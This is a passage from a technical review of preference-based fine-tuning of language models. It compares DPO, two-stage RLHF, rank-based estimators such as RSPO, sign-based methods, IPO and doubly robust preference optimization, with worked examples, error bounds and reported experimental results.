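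The experiments cast doubt on three existing explanations for the advantage of two-stage training. Both methods had the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is evidence against the idea that two-stage training does better by staying closer to it. Nearly tripling the training set with generated summaries of other posts barely changed the win rate, although extra samples were thought to make the search for a good policy easier even if they carry no new information. Online DPO also improved on the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from the starting model alone, so the advantage does not appear to depend on reward models benefiting more from varied data.

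Reward models might also generalize better to unfamiliar responses. They picked better summaries from a policy's output than DPO's implicit reward did, but they also predicted held-out human labels better on familiar data, so better generalization to unfamiliar responses can't fully explain their advantage.

Swamy and colleagues favor a generation–verification gap as the explanation: judging a finished response can be much simpler than producing a good one. They illustrate this with a maze. Checking a path only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction.

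The same difficulty arises with a language model because it writes one token at a time. For each possible next token, the best policy needs the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of finishing the response. This is a soft Q-function, and it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. The reward and the policy determine each other, but computing the policy from the reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO has to learn the policy, which is the harder of the two, directly from the labels. The two-stage method uses the labels to learn the simpler reward, then computes the policy from it without any more labels.

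This account assumes that a neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when it can represent both. If so, the first stage picks a simple reward and the second stage returns only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, so the whole procedure searches a small part of the policy class. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct fitting would give the same policy if it were restricted to that part, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than learning a reward first.

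They tested the idea in three ways. If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Reward models much smaller than the policy did indeed choose among its summaries about as well as equally large ones, and larger ones brought no clear gain. The other two tests removed the gap between judging and writing, which should also remove the advantage of two-stage training:

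- **Two-word summaries.** A response this short needs almost no planning. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9% and a further round of online DPO 23.2%, up from 6.3% for the starting model.
- **A reward that is hard to learn.** The score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary that the model never saw. DPO scored 0.354 and the further online round 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO scored 0.358.

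Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. A reward model without access to the reference summary will rank summaries poorly, and training on poor rankings shouldn't help under any theory.

Imperfect optimization is also hard to rule out. The online round improved the regularized likelihood as well as the win rate, which suggests that DPO had stopped short of the optimum that the equivalence theorem assumes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that optimization was equally imperfect for both methods. But the methods trained on different pairs, and the same optimizer may get closer to the optimum on one set than on the other. The generation–verification gap is a plausible explanation for these experiments, and the two-word test is the best evidence for it, but the experiments don't measure how many comparisons each method would need to reach a given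 error.

### When the policy class is too small

Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, DPO can fail if no policy in its class is optimal for the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the original derivation treats the policy as tabular, or able to set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards are only a small subset of all possible rewards.

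If the true reward lies outside this slice, DPO has the same problem as a reward model that is too small, even when the reward would be easy to learn. With unlimited data, it converges to the implicit reward whose win probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it was compared. Its remaining errors therefore depend most on the pairs that raters saw most often.

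Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform. The learned policy has a single parameter θ and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It can therefore make the best response more likely than the worst only by making the middle one less likely than the worst. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO correctly fits the reward difference of 1 between them by setting βθ = 1. This makes the best response the least likely of the three. The table gives the results for several mixes of comparisons at β = 1.

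| Policy | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs middle–worst | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs best–middle | −0.50 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs best–worst | −2.00 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
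| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

In the second row, training has made the policy worse than the reference policy it started from. Two-stage RLHF can't do this if it has learned the reward accurately. The reference policy is in the class and has zero penalty, so a policy with a higher penalized value must also have at least as high a reward. Broad coverage doesn't prevent this failure in DPO, since the uniform reference policy here gives every response a probability of one third.

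The example doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because its two-stage learner can represent rewards that the policy can't express. A reward model limited to the same one-parameter family would make the same mistake as DPO. The reversal also requires very lopsided data. If the pairs were drawn from the uniform reference policy, they would come in equal numbers, and DPO would achieve most of the available improvement. The risk is greater with a public dataset whose pairs came from other models.

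Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. A strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, where many different rewards push its parameters in the same direction. In the example, only the difference between the best and middle rewards affects θ, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change θ. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are the sum of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which has no effect on θ. AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward, and allows only offsets that have no effect on θ. The offsets account for the part of the rewards that the policy can't express, so the fit gives βθ = −0.5 whichever pair is most common, provided the comparisons link all three responses. This is the best choice when β is large. At β = 1 it is only approximately right, with a penalized value of 1.12 instead of 1.15.

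For a language model, AuxDPO has two offsets per comparison and enforces the restriction through a penalty in the loss. When the parameters far outnumber the comparisons, the offsets usually satisfy the restriction exactly only if they are all zero, and AuxDPO would then reduce to DPO. The practical version therefore depends on how strictly the penalty enforces the restriction. The supporting theorem assumes a large β and unlimited data, so it gives no convergence rate.

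The reported gains are nevertheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two variants of DPO but not with two-stage RLHF, so it is unclear how much AuxDPO narrows the gap between DPO and two-stage RLHF.

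## The case for using only rankings

When the link function is unknown, a learner can estimate it along with the policy. It can also ignore the link and use only the order of the comparisons, which any increasing link preserves.

Suppose three comparisons have true indices of 2, 0.5 and −1. A logistic link gives the second response win probabilities of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27, and a linear link with slope 0.2 gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. A likelihood learner that assumes the wrong curve fits the wrong numbers. But both curves put the three comparisons in the same order, so a learner that fits only the order doesn't depend on which curve is right.

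### Maximum rank correlation

Econometricians used this idea long before anyone trained language models on preferences. Han (1987) proposed it in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model. The maximum rank correlation estimator* as a way to estimate the weights of a linear index. The estimator chooses the weights that correctly order the most pairs of records with different outcomes, where a pair is correctly ordered if the record with the higher outcome also has the higher index. When the outcome is a choice between two options, the share of correctly ordered pairs is the AUC.

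The number of correct pairs jumps as the weights change, so the usual theory for smooth objectives does not apply. Sherman (1993) nevertheless proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that the estimator converges at a rate of n^(−1/2) and that its error is approximately normal in large samples. Maximum likelihood with a known link has the same rate. Sherman also derived the covariance matrix of the estimates and applied the result to binary choice.

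Ranking loses some efficiency. Kallus notes that in binary choice its variance is generally larger than the theoretical minimum for an unknown link, which a likelihood estimator that Roger Klein and Richard Spady proposed in 1993 attains. A small change in the index can only reorder comparisons whose indices are nearly equal, so ranking gives most weight to comparisons in parts of the index scale where many indices are close together. An efficient likelihood gives most weight to comparisons where the link is steep relative to the noise in the labels. If the features are normally distributed and all win probabilities are near one half, the ratio of ranking's variance to the minimum is 2/√3, so ranking needs about 15% more comparisons for the same accuracy.

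Sherman's rate applies to linear indices. *A Nonparametric Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* extends the method to functions that are increasing, concave and homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output. It proves that the estimate converges to the true function, but convergence alone does not give a rate. A language model's index need not have any of these shapes, so policy learning requires a different argument.

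### Ranking one comparison against another

RSPO, Kallus's ranking learner, chooses the policy with the highest AUC on the data. If t is the policy's index, w1 a random comparison that the second response won and w0 one that the first response won, then

AUC = P( t(w1) > t(w0) ) + ½ · P( t(w1) = t(w0) )

Suppose a policy assigns indices of 2, 0.5 and −1 to three comparisons with labels 1, 0 and 0. The AUC is 1 because the comparison labeled 1 has a higher index than both comparisons labeled 0. But the sign of the index matches only two of the three labels, because the index of 0.5 favors the second response and the first one won. Separating the labels requires a threshold between 0.5 and 2 rather than 0.

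Multiplying all three indices by 10 leaves the AUC at 1, so the AUC doesn't determine the scale of the index. The limit on the KL divergence sets the scale, and this step uses prompts but no labels. If β is fixed instead of a KL limit, ranking is not enough, because the right policy depends on the scale of the reward. The AUC does determine the direction of the index, since reversing all the signs in the example lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.

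A second version of the objective uses more pairs but requires a symmetric link, under which swapping the two responses swaps their chances of winning. The learner can then rewrite every record with the winner in second place, which changes the indices in the example to 2, −0.5 and 1. Two records are in the right order if their indices have a positive sum, so all three pairs now count and are correct. With 1,000 comparisons and evenly split labels, this version has 499,500 pairs of different records instead of 250,000. Kallus recommends it. The additional pairs reuse the same labels and the convergence rate does not change, so Kallus's description of it as essentially doubling the data for free overstates the gain.

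### From the right order to the right policy

No index has a higher AUC than the true one. When the labels are evenly split, putting two comparisons in the wrong order lowers a policy's AUC by twice the difference between their win probabilities, multiplied by how often such a pair occurs. Misordering comparisons with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore lowers AUC eight times as much as misordering an equally frequent pair with win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5.

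Many different indices share the true order. Cubing every index, for example, changes no ranking. However, a policy's indices must also add up. If response A beats B by an index of 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. Cubing turns these numbers into 1, 1 and 8, which no policy can produce. Kallus proves that when prompts have at least three responses and the comparisons are varied enough, the only change that preserves both the order and the sums is multiplication by a constant. With only two responses per prompt, there are no sums to check, so this argument fails.

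A rate also requires a link between nearly the right order and nearly the right index. Let δ be the root-mean-square distance between the true index and the learned one after the best positive rescaling. Kallus proves that for any policy already close to the highest AUC,

AUC of the true index − AUC of the policy ≥ λ · δ²

where λ is a positive constant that depends on the problem. The square comes from two effects. An index error of about δ can reorder only comparisons whose true indices are within about δ of each other, which is a fraction of about δ of all pairs. Those pairs also have win probabilities that differ by only about δ, so misordering them costs little.

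Because the relationship is squared, a high AUC is weak evidence of an accurate index. If λ is 1, an AUC shortfall of 0.01 allows an index error of 0.1, and halving that error requires reducing the shortfall to 0.0025.

The theorem assumes the link is neither flat nor vertical anywhere and the true indices spread over an interval without gaps or spikes. It also strengthens the argument about sums by showing that if some curve applied to a policy's index nearly reproduces the true index, then a straight line nearly does too.

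How fast the AUC shortfall shrinks with more data depends on how many different orderings the policy class can produce. For a tolerance ε, the relevant count is the smallest number of orderings such that every policy agrees with at least one of them on all but a fraction ε of pairs. For a simple class, this number grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent v that acts like a parameter count. For a rich class, its logarithm grows like ε^(−p), with a larger p for a richer class. Up to constants and, at p = 1, a logarithmic factor, Kallus's bounds on the L1 distance from the best policy are as follows.

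| Policy class | Bound on policy error | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | √(v · log n / n) | slightly over 4 times |
| Rich, p = 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Rich, p = 1 | n^(−1/4) | about 16 times |
| Rich, p = 2 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |

The general rate is n^(−1/(2+2p)) for p below 1 and n^(−1/(4p)) for p above 1. For simple classes, this matches Sherman's rate up to a logarithmic factor, without the restriction to linear indices. The penalized gap grows with the square of the policy's error, so it shrinks at a rate of about log n / n at the temperature that meets the KL limit. The rate is good because policies with nearly the best AUC disagree with the true order on few pairs, so chance variation in the labels has little effect on the choice among them.

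These bounds assume realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the best policy. If it doesn't, RSPO's target is the policy in the class with the highest AUC, and Kallus points out that this need not be the one closest to the best policy. The bounds also assume that the learner finds the policy with the highest AUC on the data, which is the harder condition to meet for a neural network.

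### A smooth replacement for the ranking count

The AUC changes only when two indices swap places. Almost any tiny change in a network's parameters leaves it exactly the same, so its gradient is nearly always zero and gradient training cannot maximize it. Kallus therefore replaces the count with a logistic loss. Let a_i be the index of record i with the winner in second place. The new objective is to minimize

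Σ log( 1 + exp( −(a_i + a_j) ) )

over all pairs of records i and j. DPO at β = 1 applies the same loss to each a_i alone, so Kallus calls the new method pairs-of-pairs DPO. A batch of 64 comparisons yields 4,096 terms. This adds little computation, because the model calculates each index only once.

Unlike the count it replaces, the logistic loss depends on the sizes of the indices as well as their order. In the example with a_i equal to 2, −0.5 and 1, all three pairs are in the right order, so the ranking cannot be improved. The logistic losses for these pairs are still 0.20, 0.05 and 0.47, and doubling every index would lower all of them.

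However, a loss that depends on sizes brings back an assumption about the link. The logistic loss is smallest when each index equals the log-odds of winning. Under a logistic link, the log-odds are proportional to the true index, so pairs-of-pairs DPO has the right target. Under the straight-line link from earlier, indices of 1, 1 and 2 for A over B, B over C and A over C correspond to win probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. The first two add up to 1.69 instead of 2.20, so no policy has these log-odds as its indices, and the learned policy can only approximate them. DPO has the same problem.

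For this reason, the rates in the table do not apply to pairs-of-pairs DPO. Kallus connects the two methods using general results on logistic losses, but this weakens the guarantee. If the logistic loss is within ε of its minimum, the AUC is within about √ε of its maximum, and the index error is at most about ε^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an excess loss of 0.0001 allows an AUC shortfall of 0.01 and an index error of 0.1. To halve the bound on the index error, the excess loss must fall by a factor of sixteen. Kallus regards this as a conservative worst case and notes that it improves when the labels have little noise.

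The general results measure excess loss against the best of all possible scoring functions, which is the log-odds. When the link is not logistic and no policy can match the log-odds, neither the excess loss nor the bound reaches zero, however much data is used. Pairs-of-pairs DPO is therefore a practical method that is only partly independent of the link, whereas exact ranking is independent of it but impractical to train.

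### Checking only signs

Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator in 1975. It chooses the index whose sign most often matches the label, so it predicts the winner of each comparison separately. Replacing its count of errors with a logistic loss gives DPO, and the same change to RSPO gives pairs-of-pairs DPO.

Checking only signs allows different comparisons to have different links. RSPO needs one link for all comparisons because it ranks them against each other. Suppose people judge medical answers much less reliably than jokes. The better medical answer might win 60% of the time at an index of 2, while the better joke wins 90% of the time at an index of 1. Ranking by win probability puts the joke comparison above the medical one even though its index is lower, so maximizing the AUC leads to the wrong index. The signs remain reliable because the better response wins more than half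 the time in both cases. Maximum score requires only that the better response is always more likely to win and that responses of equal reward are equally likely to win.

However, signs contain much less information about the reward. For three responses, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 imply the same winner in every comparison as true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and the KL limit is 0.27. The true rewards give the three responses probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exaggerated rewards give 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14, which lowers the expected true reward from 1.58 to 1.55. The loss is small here, but no amount of data would remove it. For linear indices, varied comparisons can still determine the weights up to scale. Kallus doubts that this is possible for much richer classes, although a policy that gets the signs right would still be useful.

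Maximum score is also slower. Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that for linear indices it converges at a rate of n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. If the learner's boundary between positive and negative indices is off by a small amount δ, the predicted winner changes in a fraction of about δ of comparisons. These are close calls, with win probabilities within about δ of one half, so the expected share of correct predictions falls by only about δ². The chance variation in this drop is about √(δ/n). The error can't be reliably detected until δ² exceeds that variation, which happens when δ is about n^(−1/3).

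Ranking avoids the slower rate because it compares each index with many others instead of only with zero. Averaging over these many thresholds smooths out the jumps, which reduces the chance variation to about δ/√n. Setting this equal to δ² gives the rate δ = n^(−1/2).

In 1992, Joel Horowitz smoothed the jumps another way, by replacing the step at zero in maximum score with a gradual curve that becomes steeper as the sample grows. If the link has s smooth derivatives, the rate is n^(−s/(2s+1)), which equals n^(−2/5) for s = 2 and approaches n^(−1/2) for very smooth links. The objective has a usable gradient, so it could in principle be used to train a language model, but Kallus warns that it may be very rough, with many local optima.

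### Asking only whether a change is an improvement

RSPO uses the index, which comes from the closed-form solution of the penalized objective. That solution is not available in general for tasks with many steps and a random environment, such as controlling a robot in wind. Zhang and Ying (2025) proposed zeroth-order sign policy optimization (ZSPO) for such tasks in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*. "Zeroth-order" means the learner estimates a direction of improvement by comparing policies, without calculating a gradient. Zhang and Ying later published a version of the work as *Sign-SZPO*.

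The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected return, the total reward over an episode, and has no KL penalty. Its policy is a network with d parameters, written θ. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction v and create a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies to produce N pairs of batches, each containing D episodes.
3. Ask raters which batch in each pair is better on average, and take a majority vote.
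4. Move θ along v if the changed policy won the vote, or in the opposite direction if it lost.

For a small μ, the two policies' returns differ by approximately μ times the inner product of v and the gradient, so the changed policy is better when v points uphill and worse when it points downhill. If the votes are correct, every step goes uphill, and the average step points along the gradient.

Sign-SZPO does not need to know the link because it uses the vote only to decide whether the changed policy is better. An earlier method, ZPG, from *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return, which requires a known link. If the changed policy wins 70% of comparisons, a logistic link gives a difference of 0.85 and the straight-line link gives 1, but both imply an improvement.

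Zhang and Ying bound the average length of the gradient at a randomly chosen iteration, apart from constants and logarithms, by

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/( √s · N^(1/4) ) + √ε_D )

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, T is the number of iterations, and s is the slope of the link function where the two returns are equal (0.25 for the Bradley–Terry model). The middle term is the effect of wrong votes, which shrinks as raters become more sensitive to small differences or as the number of votes grows.

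The last term, ε_D, is the smallest difference in return that raters can reliably detect from batches of D episodes. If they compare single episodes instead, a vote can favor the worse policy. Zhang and Ying give an example in which one policy always earns 1, while the other usually takes a gamble with a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. Suppose the second policy gambles 90% of the time and takes a certain 2 the rest of the time. Its average return is 1.1, but under a logistic link it wins only 44% of comparisons between single episodes, so a majority vote tends to reject it however many people vote. Averaging over larger batches solves this problem, because ε_D is at most of the order of H/√D, but people may be poor at judging the average quality of a large batch.

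The same trade-off affects μ. A large μ makes the approximation behind the method inaccurate, while a small one makes the two policies too similar to tell apart.

Halving the bound takes 4 times as many iterations, 16 times as many votes per iteration and 16 times as many episodes per batch, for a total of 64 times as many labels and 1,024 times as many episodes. All of this data must be new, because each iteration compares policies that did not exist before. The number of iterations also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, because a random direction in a large network is mostly unrelated to the gradient. Zhang and Ying's robot simulations needed far less data than the bound implies, with one pair of episodes per update. But those networks had only about 6,000 parameters, the simulations involved little randomness, and 101 simulated raters labeled each pair.

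Sign-SZPO's guarantee also concerns a different kind of error from RSPO's. A small gradient means that no small change to the parameters would improve the policy much, which is true of the best policy but also of local optima and plateaus. Suppose a policy with one parameter θ chooses between a response worth 1 and a response worth 0, and picks the better one with probability σ(θ). At θ = −5, it picks the better response 0.7% of the time and misses nearly all the available reward. Yet its gradient is only 0.007, so it counts as nearly stationary. Sign-SZPO's theorem cannot exclude such a result, because the learner only compares a policy with its close neighbors. RSPO's theorem guarantees a policy close to the best one, but it assumes that the learner has already found the highest AUC in the whole class.

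## The case for estimating win probabilities with bias correction

Reward modeling, DPO and RSPO all assume that each response has a reward and that people tend to choose the response with the higher one. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce all three majorities. A learner can avoid the assumption by optimizing how often its policy's responses beat the reference policy's, which is defined for any preferences.

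### A target that needs no reward

Let g(y, y′) be the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ for a given prompt. The only restriction is that g(y, y′) and g(y′, y) add up to 1. The win probability of a policy π is

p(π) = E[ g(y, y′) ], with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref

averaged over prompts. The reference policy scores 0.5 against itself. If the Bradley–Terry model happens to hold, the response with the highest reward also has the highest win probability, so both targets favor a policy that always gives that response.

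*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method with this target, identity preference optimization (IPO). The paper shows that under the Bradley–Terry model, two-stage RLHF and DPO maximize the average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. IPO instead maximizes the average probability of winning. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win probability from 0.95 to 0.99 counts as much as raising another from 0.5 to 0.84. The estimated log-odds are also infinite when every label for a pair favors the same response, which happens easily when a pair has only one or two labels. With two responses and unanimous labels, DPO moves all the probability to the winner whatever β is. IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)) if the reference policy is uniform, which is 0.62 at β = 1.

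IPO needs no preference model. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

L(π) = (1/n) · Σ ( index_i(π) − 1/(2β) )²

where the index again puts the winner's log-ratio first. If 75% of raters prefer the first of two responses, the conflicting labels balance at an index of 0.25/β. That is the difference between the two responses' win probabilities against a uniform reference policy, 0.625 and 0.375, divided by β. The loss has the right target only if both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy, and the learner must know that policy's probabilities.

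Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tried four responses, three of which form a cycle. The first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. Against a uniform reference policy, the four responses have win probabilities of 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, respectively. At β = 0.1, IPO favored the fourth response and DPO favored the first. They attribute DPO's result to the first response's 99% win rate over the second.

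However, DPO's choice must have come from the sampling or the training, not from its loss. With unlimited pairs drawn from the reference policy, the best logistic fit reproduces each response's win probability against that policy exactly, so it also ranks the fourth response first. A wrong Bradley–Terry model can therefore still rank responses correctly by win probability, as long as the pairs come from the reference policy.

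### Three estimators

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the win probability of any given policy, then search for the policy with the highest estimate. They compare three estimators, two of which use the importance weight w(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

The direct estimator relies on a preference model ĝ, which predicts the winner of any pair. The policy generates new responses, and the estimator averages their predicted chances of beating the two recorded ones:

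½ · average of [ ĝ(y, y1) + ĝ(y, y0) ], with y drawn from π

Importance sampling uses the recorded labels and no preference model. It gives a win more weight if the policy produces the winning response more often than the reference policy does:

½ · average of [ w(y1) · z + w(y0) · (1 − z) ]

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct one and adds a correction:

½ · average of [ ( w(y1) − w(y0) ) · ( z − ĝ(y1, y0) ) ]

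The last factor is the actual label minus the prediction. If the preference model consistently underrates responses that the policy favors, this difference is positive on average and the correction raises the estimate.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the new policy gives A 0.8, and raters prefer A 70% of the time. A then beats a random reference response with probability 0.6 and B does so with probability 0.4, so the new policy's true win probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If a bad preference model predicts that A beats B 40% of the time, the direct estimate is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.47, which makes the new policy look worse than the reference policy.

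The weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. In comparisons of A with B, the correction averages ½ × (1.6 − 0.4) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.18. Half the records compare A with B, and the other half compare a response with itself and contribute nothing, so the average correction over all records is 0.09. This brings the estimate to exactly 0.56.

The table shows the average estimates when the preference model is wrong in this way, and when the learner uses the wrong value, 0.6, for the reference policy's probability of A.

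| Estimator | Both right | Preference model wrong | Reference policy wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Importance sampling | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The correction works only if the preference model's predictions for the two orders of a pair add up to 1. A model that predicted 0 for both orders would give an estimate of 0.06 here, although Xu and colleagues describe that case as ordinary importance sampling.

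### Double robustness and efficiency

Double robustness means that the estimate converges to the true value if either the preference model or the reference policy is right, without the learner having to know which. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is of the order of the product of their errors. Two errors of 0.1 then leave a bias of about 0.01.

Semiparametric efficiency concerns variance. The learner estimates one number, the win probability, while the preference function and the reference policy can take any form. In this setting, there is a lower limit on the mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit if both nuisance errors go to zero and their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). Both conditions hold if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

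In the example, when both nuisance estimates are correct, the doubly robust estimator needs 428 comparisons to reach a standard error of 0.01, about half the 864 that importance sampling needs. With the bad preference model, it needs 472, only about 10% more.

### Bounds against PPO and DPO

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) chooses the policy that maximizes the doubly robust estimate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. To compare it with other methods, Xu and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and bound the expected reward that each method loses, excluding the KL penalty. In the table, v is the complexity of the policy class, e_r is the error of the reward model, and e_ref is the relative error in the reference policy's probabilities.

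| Method | Bound on lost reward, up to constants |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + e_ref · e_r |
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | β + √(v/n) + e_r |
| DPO | e^(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + e_ref |

If both nuisance errors shrink at a rate of n^(−1/4) and the learner lowers β suitably as n grows, DRPO's bound shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2) and the other two at n^(−1/4). If the Bradley–Terry model does not hold, DRPO's shortfall in win probability still has a bound of the same form, with the preference model's error in place of e_r.

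DRPO loses this advantage in two common situations. When the reward model comes from a small, correctly specified class, its error is already of order n^(−1/2), so two-stage RLHF reaches the same rate. When the learner generated the comparison pairs itself, it knows the reference policy, so e_ref is zero and DPO matches DRPO up to a logarithmic factor. DRPO should help most when the pairs come from unknown or mixed sources and the preferences are hard to model.

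The table also compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Xu and colleagues argue that the bounds for the rival methods are tight in some settings. For example, if the reference policy has a constant error, DPO has a constant loss no matter how much data it gets. But their DPO bound needs extra assumptions. These include a minimum reward gap c between the best and second-best response to every prompt, and a minimum probability for every response under the reference policy. In a language model, most possible responses have probabilities very close to zero.

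None of these bounds gives the 1/n rate that is possible for the penalized gap. They apply to a different quantity, for which the penalty is a source of bias that should vanish.

### Tests on reviews, summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator alone, on completions of movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label the comparisons, so they could calculate the true win probability of a DPO-trained policy, which was 0.681 for a 125-million-parameter model. For the wrong preference model they used random numbers between 0 and 1, and for the wrong reference policy they used the model before fine-tuning. When either the preference model or the reference policy was right, the error fell well below the error with both wrong, which barely improved after 800 comparisons.

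They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error.

| Nuisances | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Preference model wrong | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Reference policy wrong | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

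With a wrong preference model, the error levels off at about 0.13, although in theory it should go to zero. A likely reason is that the implementation capped the importance weights at 100, so the correction no longer used the true weights.

Xu and colleagues next trained policies with DRPO, using human comparisons of Reddit summaries for a 1-billion-parameter model and of chatbot replies for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran DRPO with both a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model that allows cyclic preferences, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. On summaries, both versions clearly beat DPO and PPO. The assumed reference policy there came from a different dataset and was probably wrong, which is the situation DRPO is meant for. On dialogue, the version with the general preference model did best. The Bradley–Terry version won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly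 tied with DPO.

Xu and colleagues report more baselines in their slides *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*. On summaries, DRPO won 63.5% to 72.5% of comparisons against three versions of DPO designed for noisy labels, and 98.5% against IPO. IPO has the same target, so the lopsided result probably reflects poor training or tuning. The dialogue models also answered general instructions, and a GPT-4 model compared their answers with those of the starting model. After an adjustment for length, DRPO won 86.4% of the time and DPO 83.9%, but two of the noise-resistant versions scored higher than DRPO, at 86.9% and 92.2%.

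These results don't isolate the effect of bias correction. DRPO generates new responses throughout training and scores them with a preference model, while DPO uses only the recorded pairs. Swamy and colleagues gained about 6 points on similar summaries just by generating new responses. The DPO runs also used a software library's default settings, whereas Xu and colleagues tuned PPO. The 57% against PPO on dialogue is the most informative figure because both methods used the same reward model and generated new responses, although their objectives differed.

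### When importance weights are large

The correction multiplies label noise by the importance weights, so it becomes unreliable when the new policy is far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy in the earlier example gives A a probability of only 0.1, while the new policy still gives it 0.8. The weight of A then rises from 1.6 to 8. Even if both nuisances are estimated correctly, reaching a standard error of 0.01 now requires about 5,700 comparisons instead of 428.

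This problem is worse for language models because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the new policy, the response has a weight of about 130.

Xu and colleagues limit the noise by restricting the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 when training a policy, but the cap also removes much of the protection against a wrong preference model. In the example with a weight of 8, the true win probability is 0.64 and the bad preference model gives a direct estimate of 0.43. The full correction adds 0.21, but with the weight capped at 2.5 it adds only 0.06. The estimate is then 0.49, so a policy that beats the reference policy nearly two times in three appears to lose to it more often than it wins.

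The theorems include this effect only in their constants. Let W be the largest importance weight. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the proofs multiply DRPO's sampling term √(v/n) and its product of errors by W. For PPO, they multiply only the reward error, by √W. At W = 100, DRPO needs 10,000 times as much data for its sampling term to match PPO's, and its error term is smaller than PPO's only if e_ref is below 0.1. DRPO's theoretical advantage is therefore limited to policies fairly close to the reference policy.

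### Choosing which pairs to compare

A learner that chooses its own comparisons knows exactly how likely each one was, which removes one of the two nuisances. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) uses this fact to decide which of several language models should answer each prompt. The method has a budget of T comparisons. For each prompt, it picks two models at random and a judge picks the better answer. The final policy assigns each kind of prompt to a model.

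The method picks a pair of models with probability proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the estimated chance that the first model wins. It samples an even match about 2.8 times as often as one that the stronger model wins 90% of the time. This puts more labels on uncertain comparisons, but it can waste them on two equally bad models. Roy and colleagues suggest dropping clearly inferior models as a future improvement.

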